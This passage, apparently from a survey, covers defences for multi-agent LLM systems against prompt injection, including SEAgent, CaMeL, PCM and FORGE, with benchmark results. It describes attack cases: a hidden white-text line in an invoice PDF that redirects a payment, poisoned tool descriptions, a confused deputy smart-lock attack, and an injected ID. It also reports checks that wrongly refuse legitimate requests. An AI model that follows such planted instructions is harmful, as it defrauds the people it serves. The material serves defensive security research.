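Chen and colleagues then tried checking the list before signing it, for instance by looking for obligations in the request that the list had missed. In a replay of the recorded runs, the checks blocked all the unsafe decisions caused by the planted line, but they also refused 45.8%, 11.1% and 22.2% of legitimate requests for the three models, in the order of the table. The word lists behind the checks drew on the attack's own templates, so these results are close to a best case.

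A message could instead carry evidence recorded by someone other than its sender. In Proof-Carrying Messages (*PCM*; Ghosh, 2026), a separate service logs tool calls and human approvals where agents can't edit them, and a claim counts as proven only if it comes with matching log entries. Ghosh built a benchmark with 712 false claims of the sort one agent might make to another, such as a claim that a person had approved a refund. A receiver that checked only the sender's signature accepted 643 of them (90.3%), while receivers using PCM accepted 10. All 10 cited real events that later changes had invalidated, such as a software test that passed before the code changed.

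The invoice company could use this to require a logged approval from a finance manager before anyone edits a bank account. It wouldn't help with a true claim that comes from the attacker, such as the claim that the PDF contains the new account number.

*Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) goes further by attaching the user's original request to every prompt that agents derive from it. The receiver can then compare a message with that request, using a model to score how far the step has drifted from what the user wanted. But the score is again a model's judgement, with the weaknesses that adaptive attackers exploit.

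### SEAgent: rules about the whole path

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, ignore the wording of messages and look at where information has travelled. Their system, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, which means that central rules decide what may happen and the agents can't override them. It works like this:

1. Someone labels every tool, agent and database in advance. A tool's labels describe what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive that is, and whether its output is trustworthy or private.
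2. While the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph of the information flow. Each message, tool call and result adds an arrow.
3. When an agent tries to call a tool, SEAgent searches the graph for a forbidden path that ends at that tool.
4. Depending on the rule, it blocks the call, allows it or asks the user. If no rule matches, it allows the call.

One of SEAgent's rules blocks any path from a tool that returns untrusted outside content to a tool that makes a moderately or highly sensitive change, however many agents lie in between. The invoice attack follows such a path, from the PDF through the reader agent and the orchestrator to the supplier's record. SEAgent would block the edit without reading the white line, so rewording the line would not help the attacker.

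In Ji and colleagues' tests on the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time with no defence and never with SEAgent. With SEAgent, no attacks succeeded on the InjecAgent benchmark either, including a version with poisoned databases.

The effect on usefulness is less clear. On one version of API-Bank, which tests whether agents call tools correctly, the overall score fell from 72.97% to 68.29%. The drop was larger on tasks that need two tools, from 74.39% to 50.00%. On a rewritten version, SEAgent wrongly flagged only two harmless tasks, both of which involved acting on something from Wikipedia.

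There is less evidence on multi-agent systems. Ji and colleagues show SEAgent stopping a confused deputy attack in a single case, where a browser agent with a malicious prompt asks a smart-lock agent to open the front door. In their larger multi-agent test, they switched the rules off because the tools were simulated. SEAgent completed slightly more travel tasks and clearly more mortgage tasks than an unprotected system, probably because of the way it manages memory. The test doesn't measure how often the rules would block legitimate cooperation between agents.

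In the invoice system that would happen often, since every legitimate payment begins with an untrusted PDF and ends with a sensitive action. The company could have SEAgent prompt a person each time, but that person can choose to always allow the pattern. This creates a permanent exception that would also cover the next fraudulent invoice, because it follows the same path. A better rule would also check the values in the call, which SEAgent's rule language permits, and allow only payments to accounts on an approved list.

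SEAgent does rather well at tracking where stored results came from. It clears the agents' contexts after each round of work but keeps the original requests and tool results, each with its source. When a later task needs an old result, SEAgent restores the matching arrows in the graph, so the source isn't lost in a summary. A shared database is harder to handle because its label is fixed. If the company has labelled its supplier records as trusted, a false account number already in them also counts as trusted.

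The design does not cover poisoned tool descriptions, because Ji and colleagues assume that tools come from a trusted source. The malicious currency converter described earlier does its damage without the orchestrator ever calling it, so the graph has no arrow for the converter and shows nothing suspicious.

### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

SEAgent polices agents that can, in principle, attempt anything. Another approach is to limit what agents can attempt once they have read untrusted input. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They describe six narrower designs based on the principle that untrusted input, once an agent has read it, must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

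| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little, but the agent can't react to what it finds |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a document misclassified |
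| Dual LLM | A model with tools plans the work; a second model without tools reads untrusted text and stores its answers as variables that the first can't read | Choose the value of a variable |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program in advance, and the program calls the tools and any text-processing models | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt once it has produced a query | Influence that first query |

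CaMeL combines two of these patterns. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, a privileged model writes a plan from the user's request, and a quarantined model without tools handles untrusted data. An interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the approach to multi-agent systems. When an orchestrator or a database agent receives planted text through a tool, CaMeL treats the text as data that can't change which steps come next.

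Sources disagree about how much usefulness CaMeL sacrifices. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' comparison, CaMeL completes 53.6% of AgentDojo tasks when there is no attack, against 83.0% for an undefended agent and 74.1% for their sanitiser. They couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results and took its score from published figures, so the set-ups may differ. They also found that CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Under attack, CaMeL completes 54.5% of tasks and the undefended agent 50.0%, so the overall loss of usefulness depends on how often attacks occur.

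A fixed plan can still go wrong if it tells the agent to take a crucial value from untrusted text. Ji and colleagues tested this on CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to let in a daughter whose ID was in a recent message. An attacker added a different ID to the message, and the agent carried out the correct plan with that ID instead. A stricter policy could refuse any ID that comes from a message, but it would also block what the owner had asked for.

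*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses computer-checked proofs to make this kind of limit precise. It compares an agent with a reference version of the same design. In one example, an agent answers every email with its owner's calendar, and a planted instruction makes it send the calendar a second time. The agent is provably secure in the relative sense, because an ordinary email would have revealed just as much. It is still unsafe to deploy, since anyone who emails it receives the calendar.

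The invoice company's security therefore depends mostly on its plan. Separating the models will not protect the company if the plan is to pay the account named in the invoice. But the white line cannot redirect the payment if the plan takes the amount from the invoice and the account from the supplier's record, and has no step that edits the record. A genuine change of bank then needs a separate procedure.

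Some newer designs try to recover the lost flexibility. In *Twin Agent* (2026), one agent explores the untrusted material and sends short hints to a second agent, which acts. A limit on the size of the hints controls the trade-off between security and usefulness. The design performs well on three benchmarks, but it offers no formal guarantee, and the limit may not block harmful hints as short as a bank account number. *CapLite* (2026), a defence for small models, attributes both its security and part of its loss of usefulness to the component that checks each tool call.

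### A check on each plane, or one that sees the whole path?

Most of these defences work on only one plane each. A sanitiser reads a tool's output, a signature protects a message, SECCARD examines Agent Cards, and SMSR limits the influence of poisoned memories. The fixes proposed for the A2A specification would close gaps in the message channel. Each defence works without information about the rest of the system, so it is fairly easy to add, but a fraud made of individually acceptable steps can pass them all.

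SEAgent is one of several systems that make decisions in one place, using the history behind each action. *SafeFlow* (2026) reconstructs the path from an untrusted source, through the agents, to the pending action. The defences it is compared with look only at the current prompt and the pending action. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a reference monitor whose rules can refer to the model call that produced a message, the exchange between agents that started an action, and the approvals the action depends on. For the invoice company, a rule might allow an edit to a bank account only if the action's history includes a finance manager's approval. The reasoning plane in the five-plane architecture has a similar role, making decisions that the other planes enforce.

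A central decision can be no more reliable than the history it uses. *SafeFlow* applies fixed rules to a graph, but it uses language models to annotate intentions and reconstruct context, so two runs can yield different graphs. Keeping a detailed history can also be slow. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that existing methods of tracking information flow add substantial overhead when they follow individual variables or run a task several times. SEAgent's rule checks took only three to six milliseconds on average. But it tracks which tools and agents information has passed through, not individual words, so it can't distinguish the supplier's invoice total from the attacker's account number.

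Local checks also have evidence that a central check may never receive. Only a program at the PDF tool can compare the extracted text with the visible page and detect that one line is white text on a white background. If the program discards that finding, the policy point receives what appears to be an ordinary path from an ordinary invoice. It makes sense for local checks to record their findings and for one policy point, placed directly in front of payments and edits to supplier records, to use them.

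Even that policy point covers only the company's own system. SEAgent checks tool calls, so its rules would examine the company's request to the payments agent only if the company treated that request as a tool call. Once the request is sent, the A2A protocol hides the payments firm's tools and memory, so the company can't include them in any graph it draws.
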